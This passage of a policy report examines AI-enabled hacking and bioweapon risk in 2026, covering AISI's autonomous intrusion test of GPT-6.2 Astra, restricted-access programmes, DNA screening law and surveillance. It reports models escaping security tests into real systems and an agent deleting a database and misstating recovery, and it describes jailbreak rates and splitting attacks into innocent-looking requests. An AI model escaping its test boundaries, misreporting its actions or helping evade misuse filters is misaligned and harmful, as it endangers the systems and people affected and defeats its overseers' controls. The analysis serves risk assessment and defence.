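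GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have helped. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty.

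The test runs cost little. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model work this way in its earlier simulations.

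The table compares these results with AISI's earlier tests on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to take over. The figures for that network come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | Simulated network | Planted way in | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
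| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI has not yet tested Anthropic's or Google's models on Zero Energy, so the table can't show which company's models are best.

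### How the test differed from a real attack

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. The test therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage.

An error in the set-up also made the task easier by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI compares this to starting with a foothold inside the network. The error makes the result weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, but it matters less for judging how much the models could help criminals, who often start with a stolen password.

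Zorz lists further differences. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security fixes. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, which made it simpler to explore than a typical company's network but also gave an intruder fewer ways in.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the older of the two models, was more cautious. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws, and Irregular thought it could endanger real systems, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluations are compatible if Zero Energy was not fully hardened, as the missing protection and the set-up error suggest.

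However, AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled human giving directions could improve on it.

### What one person could do with such a model

A person with an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could apparently attack a network like this one without knowing how, just by stating the goal and paying the bill. A hundred such attacks would cost about $17,000 at the median price, which many individuals could afford. AISI did not measure how much the model would add to a human attacker's abilities, but the gain for a beginner on this task would clearly be very large.

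The result is directly relevant to NotPetya, whose attackers had to break into a software supplier and stay there unnoticed before they could reach the supplier's customers. Zero Energy is evidence that a model can now do much of the work of breaking in, even when the target has taken reasonable precautions. Since nobody was watching the target, it provides no evidence about whether a model could stay unnoticed.

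Taking control of one small research company falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. To cause that much, an attacker would have to choose a victim with much greater reach, know what to do with the access, and act before the victim's staff intervened. A model could help with each of these, but AISI's test covered none of them. Most people also cannot get the version of the model that AISI tested.

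### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was the first to keep a model from the public mainly because of its hacking ability. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

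It reasoned that the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that others would soon have similar models, so defenders should get a head start. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without finding the flaw.

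The head start led to far more discoveries than repairs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, already overloaded with poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

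The figure of 75 understates what the project achieved, because Anthropic was still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public and had probably not counted some repairs. Companies that fixed their own code moved much faster. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version.

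In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, ending nine weeks of exclusive access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class with new guardrails.

### The rules in December 2026

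Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to all users, while organisations that do beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos as the same model without those safeguards. Since 6 October the programme for security work has had three levels of access, and professionals apply for the one that suits their work. The original Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

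When Fable 5 came out, a filter passed suspicious requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to the trade publication VKTR. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, so an ordinary programmer would hardly notice the restriction, while someone planning an attack would get help from the weaker model.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its safety framework reserves the highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", for models that meet either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in documentation published on 17 November,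 and AISI considers its own results consistent with the second condition.

OpenAI still sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with safeguards. It offers a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved security users through a programme called Daybreak, and monitors their activity. In June, Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

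Both companies now release their models with filters and restrict only the versions without them, so the public's protection depends on how well the filters work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who needed ten forbidden answers would need about 118 attempts on average (10 ÷ 0.085), giving OpenAI many chances to notice. But attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once may well work again, in which case the attacker would need far fewer. OpenAI tries to counter this by retesting old tricks and by making the model refuse more requests from users flagged as possible risks.

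Zhang lists user screening among developers' options and cites Anthropic's identity verification policy as an example. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under new names and give investigators a starting point, but they reveal much less about a user's intent. Bruce Ivins, whom the US government blamed for the anthrax letters, would presumably have passed any identity check for biologists.

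### Known misuse and stolen access

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models among the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse of these models it reported was a case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model without permission. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public for at most twelve weeks by the end of August. The finding also covers only what Anthropic could detect, and a careful user might have escaped detection by dividing an attack into requests that looked innocent.

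Unauthorised people may also have gained access to the restricted model. According to a VKTR headline, a group reportedly accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" without authorisation days after its launch. Even if this is true, it need not contradict Anthropic's finding, because the group could have had access to the model without using it to attack anyone.

Criminals regularly steal access to AI models and sell it to one another. In one case Anthropic describes, someone used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Identity checks offer little protection against this, because the AI company has verified the key's owner and the thief is using the owner's account.

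A key stolen from a vetted defender could be much more dangerous than one from an ordinary account, which still has the usual safeguards. Each new member also gives thieves another place to steal a key. Glasswing started with about 50 partners and added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If each of 200 members had, say, a 1% chance per year of having its key stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 87%. Monitoring could cut off a thief's access, but it might not do so in time, since AISI's fastest run took less than six hours.

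Authorised users can also cause accidents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke out of security tests and reached real systems. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords. The testers were professionals at large companies, so vetting alone does not prevent carelessness.

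### How much time the open-weight delay buys

Access rules don't apply to a model that anyone can download. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts, repeats Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models match the leading models after six months to a year. If that delay is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same calculation gives May to November 2027.

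The first of these periods has already begun, but open models may be further behind in hacking than in general ability. TechInformed reports on a government test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing. The strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers could run only some of their evaluations on Kimi K3, so its overall score is uncertain. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot has since released it for anyone to download.

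However, attackers can improve a weaker model with supporting software. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked models by the threat they posed, but an inexpensive program removed the differences between them, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. If that holds for real attacks, the useful delay is shorter than comparing the models alone suggests.

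Defenders also use up part of the delay finding a flaw, confirming it, repairing it and getting the repair onto users' machines. Suppose a company finds a flaw two months after receiving an advanced model and takes another month to confirm and report it. The maintainer then needs two months to repair it, and most users take three more to install the update, for a total of eight months. With a year's delay, those users would be safe from the flaw four months before attackers had an equivalent open model, but with a six-month delay they would be exposed for two months.

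Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong. Axios reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack for an already disclosed Windows flaw. Users who wait three months to install an update may therefore be in danger long before the open-weight delay ends. This is probably why the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to expose less to the Internet and install repairs within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

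So the delay that defenders need differs from system to system. A browser that updates itself may be safe within weeks of a fix. Many owners of the cameras and routers that Mirai hijacked never changed the default password, and no realistic delay would be long enough to protect those devices. Flaws that defenders fix stay fixed, so even a short head start has some lasting value. The head start would end at once if a thief published a closed model's weights, or if another company released an equally capable model without safeguards.

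### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Supporters of early access for defenders can point to the thousands of flaws that software makers have already found. The independent programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, thought the restriction sounded necessary because the industry needed time to prepare. Repairs have since become much more frequent. The maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone, according to Martin. One repair protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker usually has to break into each victim separately.

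Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers will nevertheless gain more than defenders for now. An AI agent can tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, but there is often no clear sign that a defence has worked. An attacker also loses little when an attack fails, while a mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect. CrowdStrike's update is an extreme example. A human therefore has to approve each defensive step, which removes much of the speed that makes agents useful. Zhang adds the older argument that an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard all of them.

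Both arguments are persuasive, but they concern different parts of defence. Searching code for flaws gives fairly clear feedback, because testers can check whether an attack works on a private copy, where mistakes harm nobody. AI probably helps software makers with this work at least as much as it helps attackers. Chismon's objection applies mainly to running a live network, where organisations must change old systems that people depend on. Early access therefore helps large software companies most, and helps a hospital with outdated computers and a small technical staff least.

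The NCSC says the free agent programs now used for AI-run attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter. According to Martin, it also says that good ordinary practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

The marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September involved only known weaknesses. Restricted access may be keeping attackers from learning of new flaws, or attackers may not need new flaws while old passwords and unpatched software still let them in. The second explanation fits the cases from 2025 and 2026 better. If it is correct, the benefits of Glasswing will become visible only when open-weight models can find the flaws that its members have been repairing.

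### Who decides who gets access

Restricted access gives a few companies considerable power. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, and all eleven were American organisations, most of them very large. They could secure their own products months before smaller competitors, and some sell security services to others. Confidentiality agreements at first stopped them from sharing what they found, though Anthropic later relaxed the restriction, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

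Supporters of open-weight models say that broad access lets more researchers inspect systems for flaws and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. Zhang acknowledges these benefits but doubts that the argument from collective defence still holds, because attackers get the same models and defenders can't yet trust AI enough to use it everywhere.

Starting with partners whose software runs on billions of devices makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible in a few months. The case for this choice weakens over time, because a small software company that waits a year for access may be exposed for much of that year. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it charges for Mythos once the free credits run out and benefits if customers see closed models as the safe choice.

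Gangwar reports that US government directives also forced Anthropic to pull earlier versions of Fable and Mythos. But a government agency would not necessarily be a more neutral gatekeeper, because an agency that wants software flaws for its own spying has a reason to leave some unrepaired. The NSA built a tool that the NotPetya attackers later used.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to do this work. In October, when Anthropic expanded access to three levels, it was still running the verification programme itself.

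## DNA screening, legal duties and surveillance

Restricting access to a model helps only until someone releases a similar one without restrictions. Some defences would still work after that. A DNA supplier can refuse an order without knowing whether the customer used AI, and a hospital can treat the victims of an attack regardless of how the attacker planned it. Governments can also regulate the companies that build models, punish attackers, or watch the whole population for signs that someone is preparing an attack. These measures differ considerably in which attackers they would stop.

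### How suppliers check DNA orders

Scientists often order DNA online from companies that build it to a given sequence. Some laboratories can also make it on site with a benchtop synthesiser. Suppliers that screen their orders use software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and their staff check who the customer is and whether that person has a legitimate use for the DNA. If the software flags an order, the supplier asks for more evidence before deciding whether to ship, refuse or report it.

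Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard DNA synthesis as the main point for intercepting misuse, because an AI model can write a plan but can't supply the physical material. Concern about DNA synthesis long predates chatbots. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. Large suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders, but for years nobody enforced the promise.

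### The MIT test

Rey Edison and Shay Toner, students of the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, tested these checks by sending disguised orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies. According to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026), 36 of them shipped the DNA. Only one company noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Twelve of the consortium's 13 members filled the order. UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, reports that the team also obtained genetic material for the toxin ricin, and that the results describe screening in October 2023. Esvelt wrote in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that such material should be "exceedingly hard" to get without authorisation.

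This is strong evidence that voluntary screening was failing in 2023, but weaker evidence about what a lone attacker could do, because Esvelt's students had an expert supervisor and receiving DNA is only an early step. Most novices in the Active Site trial could not assemble even harmless DNA with AI's help.

### Sequences redesigned by AI

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could also weaken the check on the sequence itself. Protein-design tools can propose altered versions of a toxin, and some of these sequences got past the screening software. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and Scientific American reports that patches followed quickly. The test was done entirely on computers and nobody made the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

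In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Horvitz (2026), later ran a harder version of the test on four patched tools. Two detected the altered sequences robustly without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still thinks it is urgent to develop other screening methods because design tools will keep improving.

One possible addition is a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a protein as the work of a particular AI tool. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's prototype, SynthID Bio, which marks a design without impairing the protein's function. A watermark could reassure a supplier about an unfamiliar sequence, but only if the makers of design tools agree to add one.

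### The law on DNA orders in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the requirements. Scientists with federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that the software has authorised. A violation can lead to a researcher losing federal funding for up to five years, and can count against the whole institution.

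The policy does not bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to every supplier.

| | Instrument | Whom it binds | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
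| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Federally funded life scientists and the suppliers that serve them | Loss of federal funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |

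Under Britain's voluntary guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some organisms, the customer must also prove legal authority to have the sequence. France has added synthetic DNA to its lists of regulated organisms and toxins, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that France has not told suppliers how to screen for them.

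Many countries have no rules on DNA screening. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins expect the American market to partly substitute for a treaty, because American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to follow American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. Cost need not keep small suppliers from screening, since the non-profit IBBIS gives away screening software, according to *Closing the implementation gap*.

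The DNA synthesis industry mostly wants a law requiring screening, because careful companies now compete with others that save money by not checking. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies also have an interest in screening, because it makes their own mistakes less dangerous and DNA suppliers bear most of the cost.

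### Whom screening would stop

Screening works best against the person Amodei fears most, an unskilled outsider with a chatbot. Such a person has no laboratory, research record or plausible reason to order a pathogen's DNA, so they are likely to fail the customer check even if the software misses the sequence. A refused order can also alert the authorities before anyone is hurt.

DNA screening offers much less protection against an insider. A biologist at a respected institute would usually pass the customer check, and Bruce Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters, already had the organism in a flask. A state can avoid screening by making its own DNA. Aum Shinrikyo tried to grow natural bacteria, so screening would not have affected its biological programme. Screening also does little to prevent accidents, because a careless scientist may be fully entitled to have the material that escapes.

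Experts welcomed the American policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will now screen all their customers, which would make it harder for skilled people acting alone to get dangerous DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many.

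### Duties on AI developers

The AI laws apply to the companies that build models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

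New York's RAISE Act has similar rules but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than either law by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

Under SB 53, misuse by a customer counts as a reportable critical safety incident only if it causes catastrophic harm. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, or someone is hurt because a model escaped control or its weights were stolen. A developer that caught someone using its model to extort 17 organisations would therefore probably have no duty to report it. Anthropic published accounts of such cases voluntarily. If a lone actor's early attempts are the best warning of a later disaster, the law requires reporting too late to help prevent it.

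The frameworks leave the choice of safeguards to the company. As Gounder points out, no American law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught scientists asking for risky help with biology. Amodei says that for some models such filters account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users, and worries that competitors will save money by removing theirs. SB 53 makes it harder to remove a filter quietly, since a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. But a company willing to publish a poor justification could still remove its filter.

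The European Union's AI Act regulates developers' safety practices more directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, lists weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among the risks to examine. It sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries. The code calls for outside evaluators to test most such models, but not for annual audits. Developers can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is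 higher.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that American federal officials review AI models only by agreement with the companies. It also reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The experts saw the main danger in lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states. The survey measures expert concern, and none of the laws depends on the experts being right.

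None of these laws makes it an offence for an individual to misuse a model. They affect lone actors indirectly, by giving developers a reason to find dangerous abilities before release and to keep the safeguards they have promised. This may do a lot to stop a beginner who uses a commercial chatbot, but it does little to stop someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model, although the European duties can apply to that model's developer too. A state that builds a model for its own intelligence services is unlikely to report incidents.

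### The limits of criminal law

Attacking hospitals, stealing data and making biological weapons were serious crimes long before AI. The threat of prison deters people who expect to survive and be within reach of the police. Extortionists usually want to spend the money, so a good chance of arrest may well deter them. Matthew Livelsberger and Guy Edward Bartkus both died in their own attacks, and if they had already decided to die, no prison sentence would have deterred them.

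Punishment is also a poor way to prevent accidents, because someone who doesn't foresee any harm has no reason to think about the penalty. Robert Tappan Morris's conviction depended on his intent to enter other people's computers. The owner of an AI agent that broke into a computer without being told to might not have intended even that, so the same reasoning may not apply. A court could still order a careless owner to pay compensation, but hardly anyone could pay a billion dollars, and once the possible bill is enough to bankrupt someone, increasing it gives them no more reason to be careful.

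Criminal law is more useful before an attack. Planning one is often a crime, so police can arrest someone who has not yet hurt anybody. An arrest for a different crime may also help, as it did with Aum Shinrikyo. But police have to learn of the plan in time, and a person working alone has no accomplices who might report it.

### Surveillance of everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argued that if a technology ever let almost anyone destroy a city, a society would need what he calls preventive policing, because catching most attackers would not be enough. Preventive policing is the ability to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act.

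Bostrom's example is a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag", and computers interpret the recordings as they arrive. If a computer detects suspicious activity, an officer looks at the feed and can speak to the wearer or send help, the police or a drone. Bostrom presents this as the kind of measure a world might need to survive if very destructive technology became very cheap, and does not propose introducing it now.

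In theory, surveillance would stop more kinds of lone actor than any other measure discussed here. It doesn't depend on motive, so it could catch someone who expects to die, and perhaps interrupt a careless experiment. An insider who worked alone in the laboratory late at night would have to explain why.

Such surveillance might not work, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and that the computers wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand each day. Officers would then face about 8 million false alarms a day. Even if the computers were a thousand times as accurate, officers would still get 8,000 false alarms a day, as many as there are attackers in the world. Officers who see almost nothing but false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Computer crime would be even harder to recognise, because a person attacking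 a bank and a person testing its defences both sit typing at a keyboard.

Companies already watch for misuse on a much smaller scale, but they also face the difficulty of deciding which cases to report. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker before the attack but did not tell the police. Many people write violent things and hurt nobody, so reporting every such case to the police would make the dangerous ones hard to pick out.

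The more serious objection is that the state running the system could misuse it. Recordings that help it identify a terrorist could also help it find journalists' sources, opposition organisers or members of a banned religion. Amodei worries more about powerful organisations using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to destroy. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so openly. Older autocracies were restrained by their need for people to carry out orders, because some refused. A government that no longer needs those people doesn't face that restraint.

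Bostrom accepts much of this. He warns that even building such a system and leaving it switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn it on. He thinks the danger might be worth accepting if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation. His case therefore depends on how destructive and how easy the technology is, and nothing on record comes near his example of a nuclear bomb made from household materials. For attacks that kill around fifty people, the surveillance looks far more dangerous than the harm it would prevent. It also relies on states to do the watching, and it was a state, the Soviet Union, that ran the largest secret biological weapons programme. Bostrom's answer is that the world would also need effective global governance, which is even further away.

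Ordinary police surveillance of a particular suspect, under a warrant, avoids most of these objections. But it would miss people who were not already under suspicion, and universal surveillance was attractive because it could catch them.

### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be at the places where attacks arrive, because a model usually lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a swindler. The recipient's email filter has more evidence, because it can examine the sender, the links and the thousands of identical messages sent to other people.

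They are also sceptical of keeping powerful models in a few hands. Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, so the restriction becomes steadily harder to enforce. A society that relies on it also has a single point of failure and little practice at coping if the restriction fails. They prefer resilience, by which they mean the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, including harm that nobody predicted.

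This argument fits computer crime well. Repairs, backups and staged updates protect against a lone hacker, a criminal group and a careless employee alike. With working backups, Jason Lemkin could have restored his deleted database, whatever the agent told him about recovering it. The argument also holds after open-weight models are released, when most safeguards on the model itself no longer work.

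DNA screening is a defence of the same kind, but its history is less encouraging. Twenty years passed between the smallpox purchase and a federal policy with penalties, and that policy still leaves out private buyers. An AI company can add a filter to its own model in weeks, whereas defences outside the model tend to depend on thousands of suppliers, hospitals and software owners, many of whom gain little from paying for them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these outside defences matter more in the long run, but that doesn't make model safeguards unimportant while society is still building the outside defences.

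Their approach has support in biosecurity too. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness because they help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate, according to 王. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues for paying at least as much attention to how AI can expand the solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with disease monitoring, tracing attacks to their source, medical response and stronger supply chains. As the title suggests, preparation may also discourage attacks by making them less likely to achieve much. That should deter a government more than a disturbed loner, who may not weigh the chances of success at all.

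### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei favours vaccines, better protective equipment, early detection of outbreaks and cleaner indoor air, but he regards prevention, including safeguards on AI models, as the main protection until defensive technology improves. He argues that a contagious germ spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people. Unless they are extremely quick, much of the damage will be done before they can respond. He thinks the balance between attack and defence may be easier to manage in computer security, because defenders there have at least some hope of keeping up.

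If infections double every four days and an effective response takes 40 days, they double ten times before it arrives, and each early case becomes about a thousand. If preparation cuts the delay to 20 days, each becomes 32. Amodei is right that a slow response would be disastrous, but for the same reason, any preparation that saves time is extremely valuable.

His argument is weaker for germs and poisons that do not pass easily from person to person. The anthrax in the 2001 letters, for example, did not spread from the victims to their families and neighbours. An attack of that kind could still kill more than fifty people, but doctors would not have to contain an exponentially growing outbreak.

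Some defences also need no quick response because they are in place before the attack. Amodei mentions far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Cleaner air would slow many airborne infections from the first day, before anyone had identified the germ. The main obstacle is the cost of equipping a great many buildings against an attack that may never come, though savings from fewer colds and less influenza would offset some of it.

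## How lone actors, organisations and states differ

No single defence stops every kind of attacker, so anyone choosing between defences has to know how the possible attackers differ.

The table compares lone outsiders, who have no institution supporting them; insiders, who act alone but use access their employer gave them; organised groups; and states. The examples come from cases described earlier. Two are uncertain, because more than one person may have run the Cairn campaign and no court tested the US government's case against Bruce Ivins.

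| | Lone outsider | Insider | Organised group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One, like the beginner in Addis Ababa | One, using what colleagues had built | About a dozen attackers in Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle | About 30,000 staff in the Soviet biological programme |
| Money | About $5,000 for the Cairn campaign | The army had already paid for Ivins's laboratory | Aum had assets of about $1 billion | Russia paid the officers accused over NotPetya |
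| Time | Three weeks for a hundred break-ins with Cairn | Ivins had over 20 years of paid practice | Aum kept trying for about five years | Unit 74455 had attacked Ukraine for 19 months before NotPetya |
| Materials | A computer is enough for hacking, but not for biology | Ivins had a flask of anthrax in his care | Aum made sarin but probably no dangerous anthrax | The Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria |
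| Access to models | The beginner used a stolen copy of Claude | Glasswing gave employees of its members a restricted model | ShinyHunters' affiliates used Claude | Russian spies used Claude, and a state can also run its own model |
| Recovery from failure | About 1,100 failed attempts cost the user of Cairn little | Losing the job means losing the laboratory | Aum turned to sarin when biology failed | GTG-1002 apparently passed its access to other teams |
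| Exposure to detection | The beginner had no known accomplices but gave Claude his CV | Few people had access to Ivins's flask | Police arrested three Aum leaders over a land purchase | The Soviet programme posed as a civilian drug enterprise |
| Exposure to retaliation | Paras Jha got probation and home confinement | Prosecutors were preparing charges when Ivins died | Some of Aum's leaders received death sentences | The accused officers are safe in Russia, though their organisation is under sanctions |

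Some rows mix hacking with biology, so their entries are not strictly comparable. The $5,000 that paid for a hundred break-ins would have covered little of Aum Shinrikyo's laboratory work. Recovery from failure also differs. An agent that fails to get into one website can try the next within minutes, whereas a failed culture may waste weeks of work and materials that the attacker cannot easily replace.

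AI narrows the gaps in people and time the most, because agents can do work that used to need a staff. It helps much less with materials and almost not at all with retaliation. It may even help defenders with detection, because a lone outsider who plans an attack with a commercial chatbot leaves a record with the company, while a state that uses its own model does not.

Groups have more people to do the work, but each new member adds to the risk of exposure, because that person may talk, attract the police for some unrelated reason or want to leave. Aum Shinrikyo killed a follower who wanted to leave, which kept a secret but meant the group also had to hide the killing.

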